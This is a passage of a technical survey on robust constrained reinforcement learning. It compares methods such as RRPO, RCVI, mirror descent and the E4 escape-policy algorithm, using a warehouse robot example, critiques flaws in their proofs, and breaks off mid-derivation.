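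Bossens also changed how the agent finds the worst-case model. For every state-action pair, the greedy shift moves probability to the state currently estimated to be worst, so one wrong estimate can change the whole model at once. The adversarial version represents the transition model with a second neural network, which starts at the nominal model and gradually lowers the Lagrangian, with a penalty for leaving the L1 balls. The penalty has one weight for all pairs, so it does not strictly enforce each ball, though Bossens reports that the network stayed within them in practice.

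The tests used the inventory task and two 5-by-5 grids with costly cells. Bossens trained each policy for 5,000 runs, then tested it under altered dynamics. The score is the return minus 500 times any cost above the budget.

| Test | Adversary | Worst for Lagrangian | Worst for reward | Worst for cost | Nominal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory, changed demand | −3,059 | 32 | −3,843 | −7,812 | −3,977 |
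| Grid 1, changed chance that a move succeeds | −77 | −191 | −4,826 | −200 | −134 |
| Grid 2, changed chance that a move succeeds | −48 | −317 | −276 | −31 | −259 |
| Grid 2, failed moves go in the worst direction | −1,437 | −1,451 | −1,825 | −1,259 | −1,682 |

No choice of worst model is best in every environment. Training on the worst model for cost did best on the second grid, where the main difficulty was avoiding costly cells. On the first grid, the same approach produced an agent that stayed within budget but never reached the goal in 200 steps. An agent trained on the nominal model did better there than three of the four robust versions.

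Bossens computed the radii from visit counts collected with a random policy before training. On the first grid, the radii ranged from 0.25 to 0.7. With five possible next cells, a radius of 0.7 corresponds to about 42 visits, while a ball starts to exclude distributions after only six. On the second grid, the least-visited state-action pair had about 2,900 visits. Bossens therefore did not test pairs with only two or three visits on either grid.

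### Why no price may lead to the best policy

An ordinary constrained MDP has strong duality, meaning that for some Lagrange multiplier, the maximum of the Lagrangian equals the best reward achievable within the cost limit. This holds because, for any two policies and any mixing proportion, a third policy has exactly the mixed state-action frequencies, so the achievable combinations of reward and cost form a convex set. This argument no longer works when each policy has its own worst-case models.

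Ma and colleagues show the failure with a two-state example, recast here as a robot that moves between work and a charging station. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each step at work and 0 for each step at the station. Its expected discounted number of steps at the station must be at least 0.1, which is a cost constraint with the sign reversed. At work, the robot tries to go to the station with probability $x$. Each attempt succeeds with an unknown probability between 0.25 and 0.75, and the robot returns to work after one step at the station. The discount factor is 0.5.

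Reward is lowest if attempts succeed often, and charging is lowest if they succeed seldom. The two worst cases are

$$\underline R=\frac{2}{1+0.375\,x},\qquad \underline U=\frac{2x}{8+x},$$

where $\underline U$ is the worst-case charging time. To reach 0.1, the robot needs $x=8/19$, or about 0.42, which gives a worst-case reward of 1.727. No price leads to this policy. Below a price of about 2.45 per unit of charging, the Lagrangian is highest at $x=0$, and the robot never charges. Above that price it is highest at $x=1$, which gives more charging than necessary and a reward of only 1.455. At the switching price, the highest value of the Lagrangian is 1.755, and no other price brings it lower. The difference of 0.027 from the best reward is the duality gap.

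Eliminating $x$ gives $\underline R=3/(1+\underline U)-1$ for the worst cases. The gap arises because this curve lies below the straight line between its end points. With a known success probability, the reward and charging time would always add up to 2, so the curve would be a straight line and there would be no gap.

The robot can obtain 1.755 by choosing at random at the start of each run either to try to charge at every working step, with probability 0.45, or never to try. Ma and colleagues note that Zhang and colleagues proved strong duality in 2024 for agents that draw a deterministic policy in this way. Strong duality is not guaranteed for an agent that randomises afresh at each step.

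Ma and colleagues report a much larger gap, 21/22, but they calculate it for a required charging time of 1, which no policy can meet because the highest worst-case charging time is 2/9. Their conclusion still holds for a required charging time of 0.1, though the gap is smaller. They also point out that a gap does not prove that Lagrangian methods must fail to find the best policy.

### RRPO: repairing one requirement at a time

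Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO), the method that Ma and colleagues propose, uses no price. It keeps a target for the worst-case reward and, in each iteration, computes the worst-case values of the current policy, each under its own worst model. It then does one of three things:

- If the policy violates a constraint by more than a tolerance, it takes a step to improve that constraint.
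- If the constraints hold but the reward is below the target, it takes a step to improve the reward.
- If the policy meets every requirement, it stores the policy and sets the target to the reward reached.

As printed, the algorithm does not change the policy in the third case, so an implementation needs an extra reward step there to avoid stopping at the first acceptable policy. Every improvement step uses the same rule,

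$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\eta\,Q(s,a)}{1-\gamma}\Big),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the worst-case value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, measured in reward or in the violated constraint.

After $T$ iterations, the expected shortfall from the best admissible policy's worst-case reward is of order $1/\sqrt T$ plus a term proportional to $c$, the diameter of the ambiguity set. This diameter is half the largest L1 distance between two of the set's models at any state-action pair. The constraint violation has a bound of the same form. The first version of the paper omitted the term in $c$ because of an error in the proof, which a discussion on the public review site OpenReview exposed.

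That term is decisive for an agent with visit-based L1 balls, because the diameter depends on the widest ball. A single unvisited pair raises $c$ to its maximum of 1, even if the agent knows every other pair perfectly, and the bound can then exceed the whole range of possible returns. The theorem also assumes that every policy visits every state with at least some minimum probability under its worst model. Starting runs in random states satisfies this assumption in simulation, but a physical robot would have to start some runs next to the staircase.

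Ma and colleagues set the radius by hand in their experiments. On a 4-by-6 grid, moves always succeeded in training but sometimes slipped in the test. RRPO learned a longer path that stayed clear of the obstacles, while CRPO, the non-robust method it builds on, learned the shortest path, which was riskier. In the mountain-car task, a car has to climb out of a valley without exceeding a speed of 0.06. Both methods reached the goal under normal gravity, but when gravity rose from 0.0025 to 0.003, RRPO incurred much less cost than CRPO. Both tests show that planning for a known kind of disturbance helps against that disturbance, but neither examines what happens when data are lacking.

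### How many samples, and how much memory

The methods so far choose actions from the current state alone. In *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP*, Ganguly and Ghosh (2025) prove that this can lose reward even with rectangular sets. In their example, the agent first passes through one of two states. One gives a reward of 1, and the other gives one unit of a required benefit. At the next state, the agent chooses between another unit of reward and another unit of benefit. It needs one unit of benefit in expectation.

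An agent that remembers its path chooses whichever outcome it is missing, so it always ends with one of each. An agent without memory has to guard against both worst cases. If the probability of either first state may be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, it must choose the benefit with probability 0.6, and its worst-case reward is 0.8. If both probabilities were known to be one half, it would get a reward of 1, the same as the agent with memory, so memory helps only because the probabilities are uncertain.

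Robust constrained value iteration (RCVI) adds the remaining requirement to the state. Working backwards from the last step, it computes the best mixture of at most two actions for every combination of state and remaining requirement. The adversary may change the model at every step in response to the agent's history, so a constraint that holds against it also holds under any fixed model in the ambiguity set.

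RCVI needs a number of samples of order

$$\frac{S\,A\,H^5}{\varepsilon^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $H$ is the length of a run. With high probability, the resulting policy then violates the worst-case constraint by at most $\varepsilon$. Its reward is at most $\varepsilon$ below that of the best policy that meets the requirement on every path the adversary can produce, which is a stricter condition than meeting it on average.

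The samples come from a generative model, a simulator that returns a next state for any state-action pair the agent queries. The agent draws the same number of samples for every pair, so no pair is rarely sampled. Ganguly and Ghosh set the radius of the ambiguity set by hand to represent the difference between the simulator and reality, and the radius does not shrink as samples accumulate.

The theorem also assumes that some policy meets the requirement on every path. With L1 balls and no known support, the adversary can send the warehouse robot to the staircase from any cell, so with a budget of 0.05 no policy qualifies. Ganguly and Ghosh acknowledge that the reward guarantee can become vacuous for such sets. Their experiments instead use sets based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which exclude any next state that has zero probability under the nominal model. An agent that estimates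 this model from its own data would rule out every accident it has not yet seen. The sample bound for KL sets also grows with $1/\zeta^2$, where $\zeta$ is the smallest positive transition probability, so an accident with probability 0.001 multiplies the bound by a million.

On a six-state version of RiverSwim with a cost limit of 4.5, RCVI had a test cost of 4.41, while four other methods had costs between 6.00 and 11.55. On a random ten-state problem with a limit of 15, RCVI's cost was 14.96 and the others' were between 19.8 and 24.1. Ganguly and Ghosh chose limits so strict that the memoryless methods could not meet them. At higher limits, the other methods also met them and earned similar rewards. The RiverSwim experiment used 12 million samples, whereas the theorem would require more than $10^{16}$ for $\varepsilon=1$, ignoring constant factors.

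### Mirror descent for policy and model

RRPO's exponential update is a form of mirror descent, which improves a policy while penalising its distance from the previous one. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens and Nitanda, 2025) applies mirror descent to both the policy and the transition model. The algorithm updates the policy over several steps to improve the Lagrangian, then updates the transition model over further steps to worsen the Lagrangian within the ambiguity set, and finally updates the Lagrange multiplier.

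With exact gradients, the error in the worst-case Lagrangian falls in proportion to $1/T$. Adding a bonus for randomness makes the error fall exponentially, but the policy then converges to the best one for the objective with the bonus, which may not be best for the original objective. With estimates from $T$ simulator samples, the error falls roughly as $T^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes about eight times as many samples.

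These rates require a starting distribution that includes every state and, for each model in the set, a policy that satisfies the constraints with a margin. The sample-based result also requires the largest L1 radius to be small. At $\gamma=0.99$, with one constraint and five actions, the theorem's limit on this radius is below $10^{-8}$ before multiplying by an unspecified constant. Because the limit applies to the largest radius, one rarely visited state-action pair is enough to violate it.

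The sample-based guarantee for the constraint applies to the average cost over all iterations, where each policy's cost is measured under the adversary's model at that iteration. Iterations below budget can offset one far above it, so the average does not bound the last policy's worst-case cost.

Bossens and Nitanda tested the method with ranges of dynamics they chose by hand. One task was to balance a pole on a cart while keeping the cart slow, again scored by return minus a penalty for excess cost. After 20,000 training steps, robust training had raised the lowest score across the test environments from 8.6 to 25.3, while the mean fell only from 35.5 to 34.3. After 200,000 steps, the lowest score with robust training was 12.3, compared with 21.6 for an older non-robust method. In an inventory task whose constraint was hard to satisfy with any method, the best robust and non-robust versions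 ended with nearly the same score, about −838.

### What the methods offer for a rarely visited pair

| Method | Source of the radius | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Russel and colleagues | Visit counts | Convergence to a local saddle point |
| Bossens | Visit counts, collected once before training | Correct gradient steps; the aim is a safe final policy |
| Ma and colleagues | Set by hand | Final policy, with an error that grows with the set |
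| Ganguly and Ghosh | Set by hand | Final policy |
| Bossens and Nitanda | Set by hand in the tests | Average over the policies tried in simulation |

A radius set by hand is dangerous where data are scarce. For the shortcut that the robot has taken three times without a collision, a radius of 0.1 gives a worst-case collision probability of 0.05. This exactly meets the budget, so the robot is allowed to take the shortcut every time. A radius based on visit counts prevents this, but it also produces very wide balls, for which the convergence theorems give little or no assurance.

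With any of these methods, the robot can stay safe even if the optimiser converges poorly, because policies can be tested in simulation before the robot runs them. The robot can compute a policy's worst-case cost with the robust Bellman equation and reject the policy if that cost exceeds the budget. A poor optimiser then reduces reward, but the budget still holds as long as the ambiguity set contains the true model. If every candidate fails the check, the robot has no policy to run, which happens when the balls around its starting point are still too wide.

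## The E4 algorithm and its escape policy for unknown states

*Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E^4)* (Bossens and Bishop, 2021) applies the worst case mainly where the data are sparse, instead of checking whole runs against the worst model. Its algorithm, E4, divides the states into known ones, where the agent relies on its estimates, and unknown ones, which the agent enters only on short excursions. During an excursion, the agent keeps ready an escape policy that brings it back to the known states at a limited expected cost, even under the worst model in the ambiguity set.

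### E3 and the idea of a known state

E4 extends E3 (Explicit Explore or Exploit). *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) proved that an agent using E3 can find a near-optimal policy in any MDP in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. E3 maximises reward and has no cost limit.

A state becomes known once the agent has tried every action there at least $m_{\text{known}}$ times, a threshold of order

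$$\Big(\frac{S\,T\,G}{\varepsilon}\Big)^4\ln\frac1\delta,$$

times a factor for the variance of the rewards. Here $\varepsilon$ is the error that the user tolerates in a policy's expected reward, and $G$ is the most reward a run can bring. $T$ is the number of steps after which discounting leaves at most $\varepsilon$ still to come. The fourth power arises because the proof requires each transition probability to be accurate to about $(\varepsilon/STG)^2$, and the number of visits needed grows with the inverse square of the accuracy.

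In an unknown state, the agent takes the action it has tried least often there. Kearns and Singh call this balanced wandering. The agent stops wandering in a state once that state is known, so it can wander for only a limited number of steps before every state is known.

In the known states, the agent plans with a reduced model that merges all unknown states into one end state. It uses this model to compute an exploitation policy, which earns the most reward without leaving the known states, and an exploration policy, which is the most likely to reach the end state within $T$ steps. Either the exploitation policy earns within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, or the exploration policy has a useful chance of reaching an unknown state. If the best policy earns over $\varepsilon$ more than the exploitation policy, the difference must come from runs that leave the known states. No run earns more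 than $G$, so the best policy leaves with probability above $\varepsilon/G$, and the exploration policy leaves at least as often. With rewards of at most 1, $\gamma=0.98$ and $\varepsilon=1$, this probability is at least one in 50.

Balanced wandering is dangerous without a cost limit. A robot beside the staircase would drive towards it as often as in any other direction until the cell was known.

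### One cycle of E4

E3 can start without any known states, but E4 needs some from the beginning. It also needs a safe return policy for each of them, meaning a policy that keeps the agent among known states for $T$ steps at little cost. For a robot, this may simply be standing still. The agent divides its budget $B$ into allowances $B_{\text{explore}}$, $B_{\text{escape}}$ and $B_{\text{return}}$, and repeats the following cycle:

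1. From a known state, it follows an exploration policy for up to $T$ steps. The policy's estimated cost within the known states may be at most $B_{\text{explore}}-2\varepsilon$. The margin covers errors in the model and costs after step $T$.
2. When it reaches an unknown state, it computes an escape policy and starts balanced wandering.
3. When the cost of the excursion so far plus the worst-case cost of leaving gets close to $B_{\text{escape}}$, it switches to the escape policy and follows it back to a known state.
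4. It then follows a safe return policy for $T$ steps. The expected cost of these steps, without discounting, is at most $B_{\text{return}}-\varepsilon$.

The last step keeps the costs of excursions from adding up. With $\gamma=0.98$ and costs of at most 1 per step, $T$ is 196 for $\varepsilon=1$, and the total discounted cost after 196 steps is less than 1. The next excursion therefore adds little to the discounted cost measured from the start of the robot's return.

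The agent exploits instead of exploring when the exploitation policy is already near-optimal. It cannot check this directly because it does not know the best possible reward. Bossens and Bishop therefore suggest exploring while the chance of finding an unknown state is likely to exceed $\varepsilon/G$, and exploiting afterwards.

### The Worst-case Escape Lemma

The escape policy is the solution to a separate problem that contains only the unknown states and ends when the agent reaches a known one. Every step in this problem has cost $c_{\max}$, the highest possible, so the agent cannot underestimate the cost of a state it has never seen. The only remaining uncertainty is where the agent's actions lead, which the ambiguity set covers.

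Let $U$ be the number of unknown states, and suppose that the ambiguity set for each state-action pair contains the true distribution with probability at least $1-\delta_\psi$. According to the lemma, if the escape policy's worst-case cost is at most $B_{\text{escape}}$, its true expected cost among the unknown states is also at most $B_{\text{escape}}$, with probability at least $1-UA\delta_\psi$. The proof has three steps:

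1. By a union bound over the $UA$ pairs, the true model $p^*$ lies in the ambiguity set $\mathcal P$ with probability at least $1-UA\delta_\psi$.
2. Every step costs $c_{\max}$ in the estimated problem and in the true one, so the two differ only in their transition models.
3. Hence, if $p^*\in\mathcal P$, the policy's true cost satisfies $C(\pi,p^*)\le\max_{p\in\mathcal P}C(\pi,p)\le B_{\text{escape}}$.

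Every step has the same cost, so the escape route with the lowest cost is also the quickest in discounted time. An agent with rectangular sets can therefore find the best escape policy with the robust Bellman equation for a single objective, without a Lagrange multiplier. Bossens and Bishop propose the robust constrained policy gradient to find this policy and sketch linear and dynamic programming as alternatives.

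The lemma also claims that the agent spends at most $T'$ steps among the unknown states, where $T'$ is the smallest number of steps that uses up $B_{\text{escape}}$ at full cost. With $\gamma=0.98$, $c_{\max}=1$ and an escape budget of 18, $T'$ is 23. The bound on expected cost holds, but it does not limit the length of every run, so the bound on time fails. For example, a policy that gets out with probability 0.037 at each step has an expected cost of 17.8, which is within the budget, yet it stays longer than 23 steps in 42 per cent of runs. Even its average stay is 27 steps, because discounting reduces the cost of later steps.

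### When to stop wandering

Let $C_t$ be the discounted cost of the excursion after $t$ steps, and $J(s')$ the worst-case cost of escaping from state $s'$. The agent switches to the escape policy as soon as

$$C_t+\gamma^t\max_{a,\,p}\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s_t,a)\,J(s')\ \ge\ B_{\text{escape}}-c_{\max}.$$

The rule covers the worst action and the worst model one step ahead, and it allows $c_{\max}$ for the step itself. If the left side is below the limit, the agent can take one more step and then escape without exceeding the limit on average.

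Because the rule uses an average, it can allow excursions whose expected cost exceeds the budget. Suppose that the escape budget is 10, each step costs 1 and discounting is negligible. After four steps, the robot reaches a junction where the action it has tried least leads with equal probability to a cell one step from the known states or to a cell eight steps away. The average cost of leaving from the next cell is therefore 4.5, and the rule allows the action because $4+4.5$ is below 9. If the robot lands in the distant cell, the excursion costs $4+1+8=13$. If it lands near the exit, it may continue to wander there until the total cost reaches 9, when the rule stops it. The expected cost is then $(13+9)/2=11$, which is more than the budget.

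Bossens and Bishop's proof for the rule does not account for this. It relies on one step costing at most $c_{\max}$, but a step can also take the agent to a state from which escape costs much more. The agent can avoid the problem if the rule uses the highest escape cost among the possible next states instead of the average. The cost so far plus the worst-case expected cost of escape then stays within the escape budget at every step, but excursions are shorter.

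A related gap in the printed algorithm is that it ends each excursion after $T'$ steps and starts the safe return policy even if the agent is still in an unknown state, where that policy is undefined. This can happen when an escape is slow. It can also happen when the agent wanders without incurring any cost, because the algorithm adds up observed costs while the proof uses $c_{\max}$ for every step. An implementation should count $c_{\max}$ for every step and follow the escape policy until the agent leaves the unknown states.

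### Dividing a budget of 25

Bossens and Bishop illustrate the division of the budget with $B=25$, $\gamma=0.98$, $c_{\max}=1$ and $\varepsilon=1$. The diameter of the problem is 3. This is the longest expected journey between any two states, measured in steps, if the agent uses the best policy for each journey. An excursion needs room for at least four steps, one to wander and three to escape. With $B_{\text{return}}=5$, the exploration budget is

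$$B_{\text{explore}}=25-4-2\cdot5+1=12.$$

This leaves room for the worst case, in which a robot that has just begun a safe return spends 4 on it, 12 on the next exploration, 4 on the excursion and 5 on the return after that, for a total of 25.

The smallest excursion budget is therefore 4, and $T_{\min}$ is the number of full-cost steps needed to use it up. Four such steps have a discounted cost of 3.88 and five have a discounted cost of 4.80, so $T_{\min}=5$. The paper gives 3, which is too few for the required four steps.

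When exploration has cost less than its allowance, the robot can stay longer among the unknown states. The limit depends on the path it has just taken, because the budget must hold from every state along that path. For a known state $k$ steps before the first unknown one, with discounted cost $C_k$ on the way, the requirement is

$$C_k+\gamma^kB_{\text{escape}}+\gamma^{k+1}B_{\text{return}}\le B.$$

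In the example, the last nine steps cost 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1. The requirement is strictest for the state five steps before the unknown one, from which the path costs 4.31:

$$B_{\text{escape}}\le\frac{25-4.31}{0.98^5}-0.98\cdot5\approx17.98.$$

Counting from the first unknown state gives a looser limit of 20.1. At full cost, 22 steps total 17.94 and 23 steps total 18.58, so $T'=23$. The paper reports an escape budget of 17.53 and $T'=21$. Its path costs fit a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.98, and even a budget of 17.53 would give $T'=22$.

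If the robot can escape from anywhere in three steps, even under the worst model, the switching rule lets it explore for 18 steps. The excursion then takes 21 steps and has a cost of at most 17.29. Afterwards the robot spends 196 steps on its safe return, so it collects new data in fewer than one in ten steps.

The division also lowers reward. After the margin of $2\varepsilon$, a policy in the known states may have an estimated cost of at most 10, although the user allows 25. The proof that the final policy is near-optimal assumes that this restriction lowers reward only slightly. Bossens and Bishop suggest raising the exploration budget towards the full budget once most states are known.

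They also argue that the excursion budget never falls below its minimum of 4, but this assumes that exploration costs no more than its expected limit, and in a single run it can cost more. If each of the last 26 steps has cost 1, the requirement leaves 2.83 for the excursion, but a three-step escape costs 2.94. The robot should therefore calculate the excursion budget before it enters an unknown state, and turn back if the budget is too small.

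### The guarantee during learning

E4's main theorem has two parts. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the algorithm finds a policy that satisfies the constraint and whose reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, after a polynomial number of steps. And at any time during learning, the expected discounted cost from that moment on is at most $B$ with probability at least

$$1-(UA\delta_\psi+\delta).$$

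The term $UA\delta_\psi$ accounts for ambiguity sets that do not contain the true model, and $\delta$ accounts for errors in the known states, including safe returns that fail to stay in those states.

The guarantee weakens as the number of unknown state-action pairs grows. With 91 unknown states and five actions, there are 455 pairs. If each ambiguity set fails with probability 0.0001, the first term is 0.046, and with $\delta=0.05$ the guarantee holds with probability at least 0.90. If each set failed with probability 0.05, the first term would be about 23, so the lower bound on that probability would be negative and therefore useless.

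The proof fixes an arbitrary moment and shows that the cost limit holds from then on. If the ambiguity set stays the same throughout learning, for example because it comes from a map, a single coverage event is enough for every moment. If the agent recomputes its sets from growing visit counts, it needs the slightly larger radius of Bourel and colleagues. The proof also requires the stricter switching rule.

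Even then, the guarantee limits only the rate of harm during learning, and the total grows with the length of the learning period. With $\gamma=0.98$, a cost of 0.5 at every step forever has a discounted total of exactly 25, so it meets the budget from every step onward. The robot would still collide once every two steps on average.

### No way out of a state without data

The lemma is useful only if some escape policy has a low enough worst-case cost. At first, no escape policy does when the L1 balls are computed from visit counts. (Bossens and Bishop print the standard radius with the logarithm outside the square root and $1-\delta_\psi$ where the failure probability should be.) In the warehouse, the ball for a state-action pair with fewer than 40 visits contains every distribution, including one that leaves the robot where it is. Under that model the robot never escapes, and with $\gamma=0.98$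 its cost is 50, twice the whole budget.

Bossens and Bishop exclude such cases by assuming that the worst-case diameter is at most $T'-1$. They define this diameter as the largest expected number of steps between any two states when the agent follows the best policy for getting from one to the other under the worst model in the ambiguity set. An escape that takes at most $T'-1$ steps on average always has a cost below $B_{\text{escape}}$, so under this assumption an acceptable escape policy exists. But the worst-case diameter is infinite if, in some state, the ball for every action covers the whole simplex, meaning all distributions over the next states.

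If the support is unknown, a single such state is enough to make the escape from all the others fail, because in the worst-case model, as with the staircase, the robot can jump to that state from anywhere and then stays there.

The printed algorithm makes matters worse by computing the escape policy only after the robot has entered an unknown state. If no policy meets the escape budget, it is then too late to avoid that state. The robot could run the same calculation before entering, but with balls based only on visits, it would never enter.

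### Action models from an expert

Bossens and Bishop acknowledge that ambiguity sets built from counts are too large for unknown states, and suggest using prior knowledge, with Bayesian credible regions and a set of action models written by an expert as two options. Each action model gives the typical result of an action in some part of the environment, for example that a move east ends one cell to the east. This result occurs with probability $1-\tau$, and otherwise the agent ends up somewhere in a small neighbourhood. The expert does not need to know $\tau$ exactly, because the ambiguity set contains all values up to a limit.

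Such knowledge makes escape possible. Suppose the warehouse robot is in a corridor, three cells from the known area, and an expert knows that moves succeed with probability at least 0.9. Even if every failed move takes the robot one cell in the wrong direction, it gets closer by an average of 0.8 cells per step and reaches the known area after 3.75 steps on average. To get the same worst case from an L1 ball, a robot that knows the five possible next cells would need about 630 visits to each state-action pair on its way, with the move succeeding every time, and it cannot make those visits safely without an escape policy.

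The paper's example is a 10-by-10 grid surrounded by walls. The agent can move in four directions or stay, and its actions fail with probability 0.05. Hitting a wall costs 1, the budget is 10 and $\gamma$ is 0.99. At the start, nine cells along the south wall are known and the other 91 are unknown. The expert knows that opposite walls are at least five steps apart, but not the size of the grid, and supplies five action models. One describes open floor, and the other four each describe a wall, where a move towards the wall leaves the agent in place. All five models allow failure probabilities of up to 0.1.

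When the agent reaches the tenth cell in the row, it has gone far enough east that it might be next to the east wall, so the set now includes the model in which another move east certainly hits that wall. For a move away from the walls, the worst-case probability of a collision is 0.1, twice the true value. The agent wanders for a few steps, goes back and waits. Later, when only a few cells along the north wall are still unknown, the set contains just the north-wall model and there are several ways out, so the agent explores faster.

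However, the grid does not meet the theorem's conditions. The escape budget in the illustration is 5, which gives $T'=6$ at $\gamma=0.99$, so the worst-case diameter may be at most 5, but opposite corners of the grid are 18 moves apart. Bossens and Bishop acknowledge that the diameter is too large and argue that this matters less when the agent can retrace its steps. This is reasonable, because a safe excursion depends only on the route from the agent's current cell to the nearest known one. But without the diameter condition, an escape policy is not guaranteed in advance, so the agent has to check that one exists before each step, including the first step into an unknown cell.

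With action models, coverage depends on the expert. The probability $\delta_\psi$ measures how often the expert's description is wrong, and visits to other states can't confirm it. If the floor of an unvisited aisle slopes towards the loading ramp and none of the models includes a slope, the true model is outside the set, and the escape policy can exceed its budget even if every calculation is correct.

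### A threshold of $10^{32}$ visits

In the known states, E4 relies on the visit threshold instead of a worst case. Bossens and Bishop work out the constants that the proof leaves open and arrive, for rewards and costs of at most 1, at

$$m_{\text{known}}=\frac A2\,\ln\frac2\delta\cdot144^2\cdot\Big(\frac{S\,T\,G}{\varepsilon}\Big)^4.$$

For their grid, $S=100$, $A=5$ and $G=100$. With $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, $T$ is 461 and the threshold is about $9\times10^{31}$ visits for each state, which is too many to reach in practice. Raising the tolerance $\varepsilon$ to 5 still leaves the threshold above $10^{28}$, and the margin of $2\varepsilon$ would then take up the grid's whole budget, leaving no room for any cost.

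Most of this comes from the method of proof, which requires every transition probability to be accurate to about $3\times10^{-16}$. A bound based on the L1 distance is far less demanding. If all estimates are within a distance $\psi$ of the truth, the error in any policy's expected cost is at most

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac\psi2\cdot\frac{c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}=4{,}950\,\psi.$$

An error of 1 then allows a radius of 0.0002, which takes about four billion visits to each pair. This is still too many for a physical robot, but more than $10^{21}$ times fewer.

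Kearns and Singh did not seriously try to keep their bounds small and said the bounds were far too large to claim practical relevance, but they expected the ideas behind the algorithm to be useful. Bossens and Bishop suggest starting with a large $\varepsilon$ and lowering it later, or using Bernstein's inequality when rewards and costs vary little. They report no experiments, so there is no evidence of how E4 performs with a threshold low enough to be practical.

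With a much lower threshold, the estimates in the known states are too inaccurate for the proof. The agent could compensate by applying the worst-case constraint in those states too, which the algorithm allows. The L1 balls would then account for the remaining error, and a cautious policy could pass the check long before the estimates were accurate enough for every policy. The threshold would only determine where the agent wanders and where it plans. The agent would still need its first known states, and a safe way to remain in them, before it had learned anything.

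## Learning without violations by starting from a known safe policy

Unlike E4, which starts from a few known states, other methods start from a safe baseline policy that covers every state and that the designer already knows will stay within the budget. For example, a delivery robot might have a slow route that an engineer has programmed and checked. The robot can always run this policy, even when its L1 balls are too wide for any policy to pass the worst-case check. It must then learn how far it can safely depart from the baseline.

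### Changing the baseline only where the data allow it

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, studied an agent that learns from stored data and cannot experiment. A company, for example, has records of its current policy $\pi_B$ and wants a better one. There is no cost budget in this problem. A new policy counts as safe if its expected reward is at least as high as the baseline's. With an L1 ball around each estimated distribution, the agent solves

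$$\max_\pi\ \min_{p\in\mathcal P}\ \big[R(\pi,p)-R(\pi_B,p)\big].$$

The baseline scores zero, so the best policy scores at least zero. If the true model is in the set, the new policy therefore earns at least as much as the baseline.

The usual test compares the lowest reward of the new policy with the highest reward of the baseline, so it evaluates them under different models. Suppose the baseline route and a new route both end in the same little-known aisle, which is worth either 10 or −10, and the new route also saves time worth 1. The new route is then worth 11 or −9, and the baseline 10 or −10. The usual test compares −9 with 10 and rejects the new route, although it is better by 1 under both models. Petrik and colleagues compare the routes under the same model, so the shared uncertainty cancels out.

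The best policy may have to be random. Suppose one change to the baseline gains 1 under the first of two models and nothing under the second, while another change does the reverse. Neither change guarantees a gain on its own, but choosing between them with a fair coin flip guarantees an expected gain of one half under either model.

Finding the best policy is NP-hard even with rectangular sets. Finding the worst model for a given policy is also NP-hard, because a single model must minimize the new policy's reward relative to the baseline's. Petrik and colleagues therefore propose an approximation that sets the radius to zero for the baseline's actions. The baseline's reward is then the same under every model, so the problem becomes an ordinary robust MDP. The agent follows the baseline where other actions are uncertain and departs from it where the data support an improvement.

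The justification given for the zero radius is that stored data usually come from running the baseline, so the baseline's actions have high visit counts. This does not hold in states that the baseline seldom reaches. If the robot has taken the baseline's action in such a state three times without a collision, the approximation treats the action as certain to avoid collisions. A new policy may lead the robot to that state more often, and the safety proof does not cover this case.

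The exact method is useful when data are uneven because the bound on its loss relative to the best policy depends on the radii averaged over the states that the best policy and the baseline visit. A wide ball in a state that neither visits does not increase this bound. The corresponding bound for a policy optimised on the nominal model uses the largest radius over all states.

In the main experiment, the states formed a grid that represented a customer's progress through a website and satisfaction with it. The baseline policy ignored satisfaction. With few samples, the approximate method improved considerably on the baseline and did better than the alternatives, while the policy optimised on the nominal model could be much worse than the baseline. In a second experiment, the agent used a battery to buy and sell energy. It was given the battery's physics but had to estimate how prices move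 from data in which high prices were rare. The approximate method also did best in most cases in this experiment.

The same comparison would work for a cost budget $B$. If the baseline's expected cost is $c_0$, a new policy is safe when its cost exceeds the baseline's by at most $B-c_0$ under every model in the set. The baseline always passes this test. The online algorithms below instead bound each policy's total cost, and the baseline can fail that test until the agent has collected enough data.

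### Optimism and violations of order √K

An agent that collects its own data can also use the ambiguity set optimistically. OptCMDP, which Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta introduced in 2020, jointly chooses a policy and a model from the set to maximize reward. The policy has to meet the budget only under the chosen model.

Over $K$ runs, the reward that OptCMDP loses and its total cost above the budget are both at most of order $\sqrt K$. The average excess cost per run therefore shrinks towards zero, but the total can keep growing, and a hundred times as many runs can produce ten times the excess. The total counts only policies whose expected cost is over budget, so policies under budget do not offset them.

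### Why inflated costs cover the worst case

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) showed that an agent with a safe baseline can avoid all violations and still lose reward only of order $\sqrt K$. The paper's algorithm, OptPess-LP, adds a penalty to the cost of every state-action pair, with larger penalties for pairs that have been visited less, and requires the penalised cost to stay within the budget.

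Each run has $H$ steps without discounting, and the cost of a step lies between 0 and 1. The transition probabilities may differ from step to step, so the agent counts its visits $n$ separately for each pair and step. It also has to estimate the costs, which it observes with noise. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every estimated cost and every estimated transition probability is within

$$\beta=\sqrt{\frac Zn},\qquad Z=\ln\frac{16S^2AHK}{\delta}$$

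of its true value in all $K$ runs. The L1 distance between the true and the nominal distribution is then at most $S\beta$. OptPess-LP replaces the estimated cost $\hat c$ by

$$\tilde c=\hat c+(1+HS)\,\beta.$$

One $\beta$ covers the error in the cost itself. The remaining $HS\beta$ covers the worst case over the transition models, by the following argument.

Let $p$ be any model in the set and $\hat p$ the nominal one, and let $J_{h+1}(s')$ be the expected cost under $p$ from step $h+1$ onwards. Start with a run that follows $p$ throughout and switch its transitions to $\hat p$ one step at a time, beginning with the first. Switching step $h$ changes only the probabilities of the next state, and from there the run still follows $p$. Adding up the changes gives the value-difference identity:

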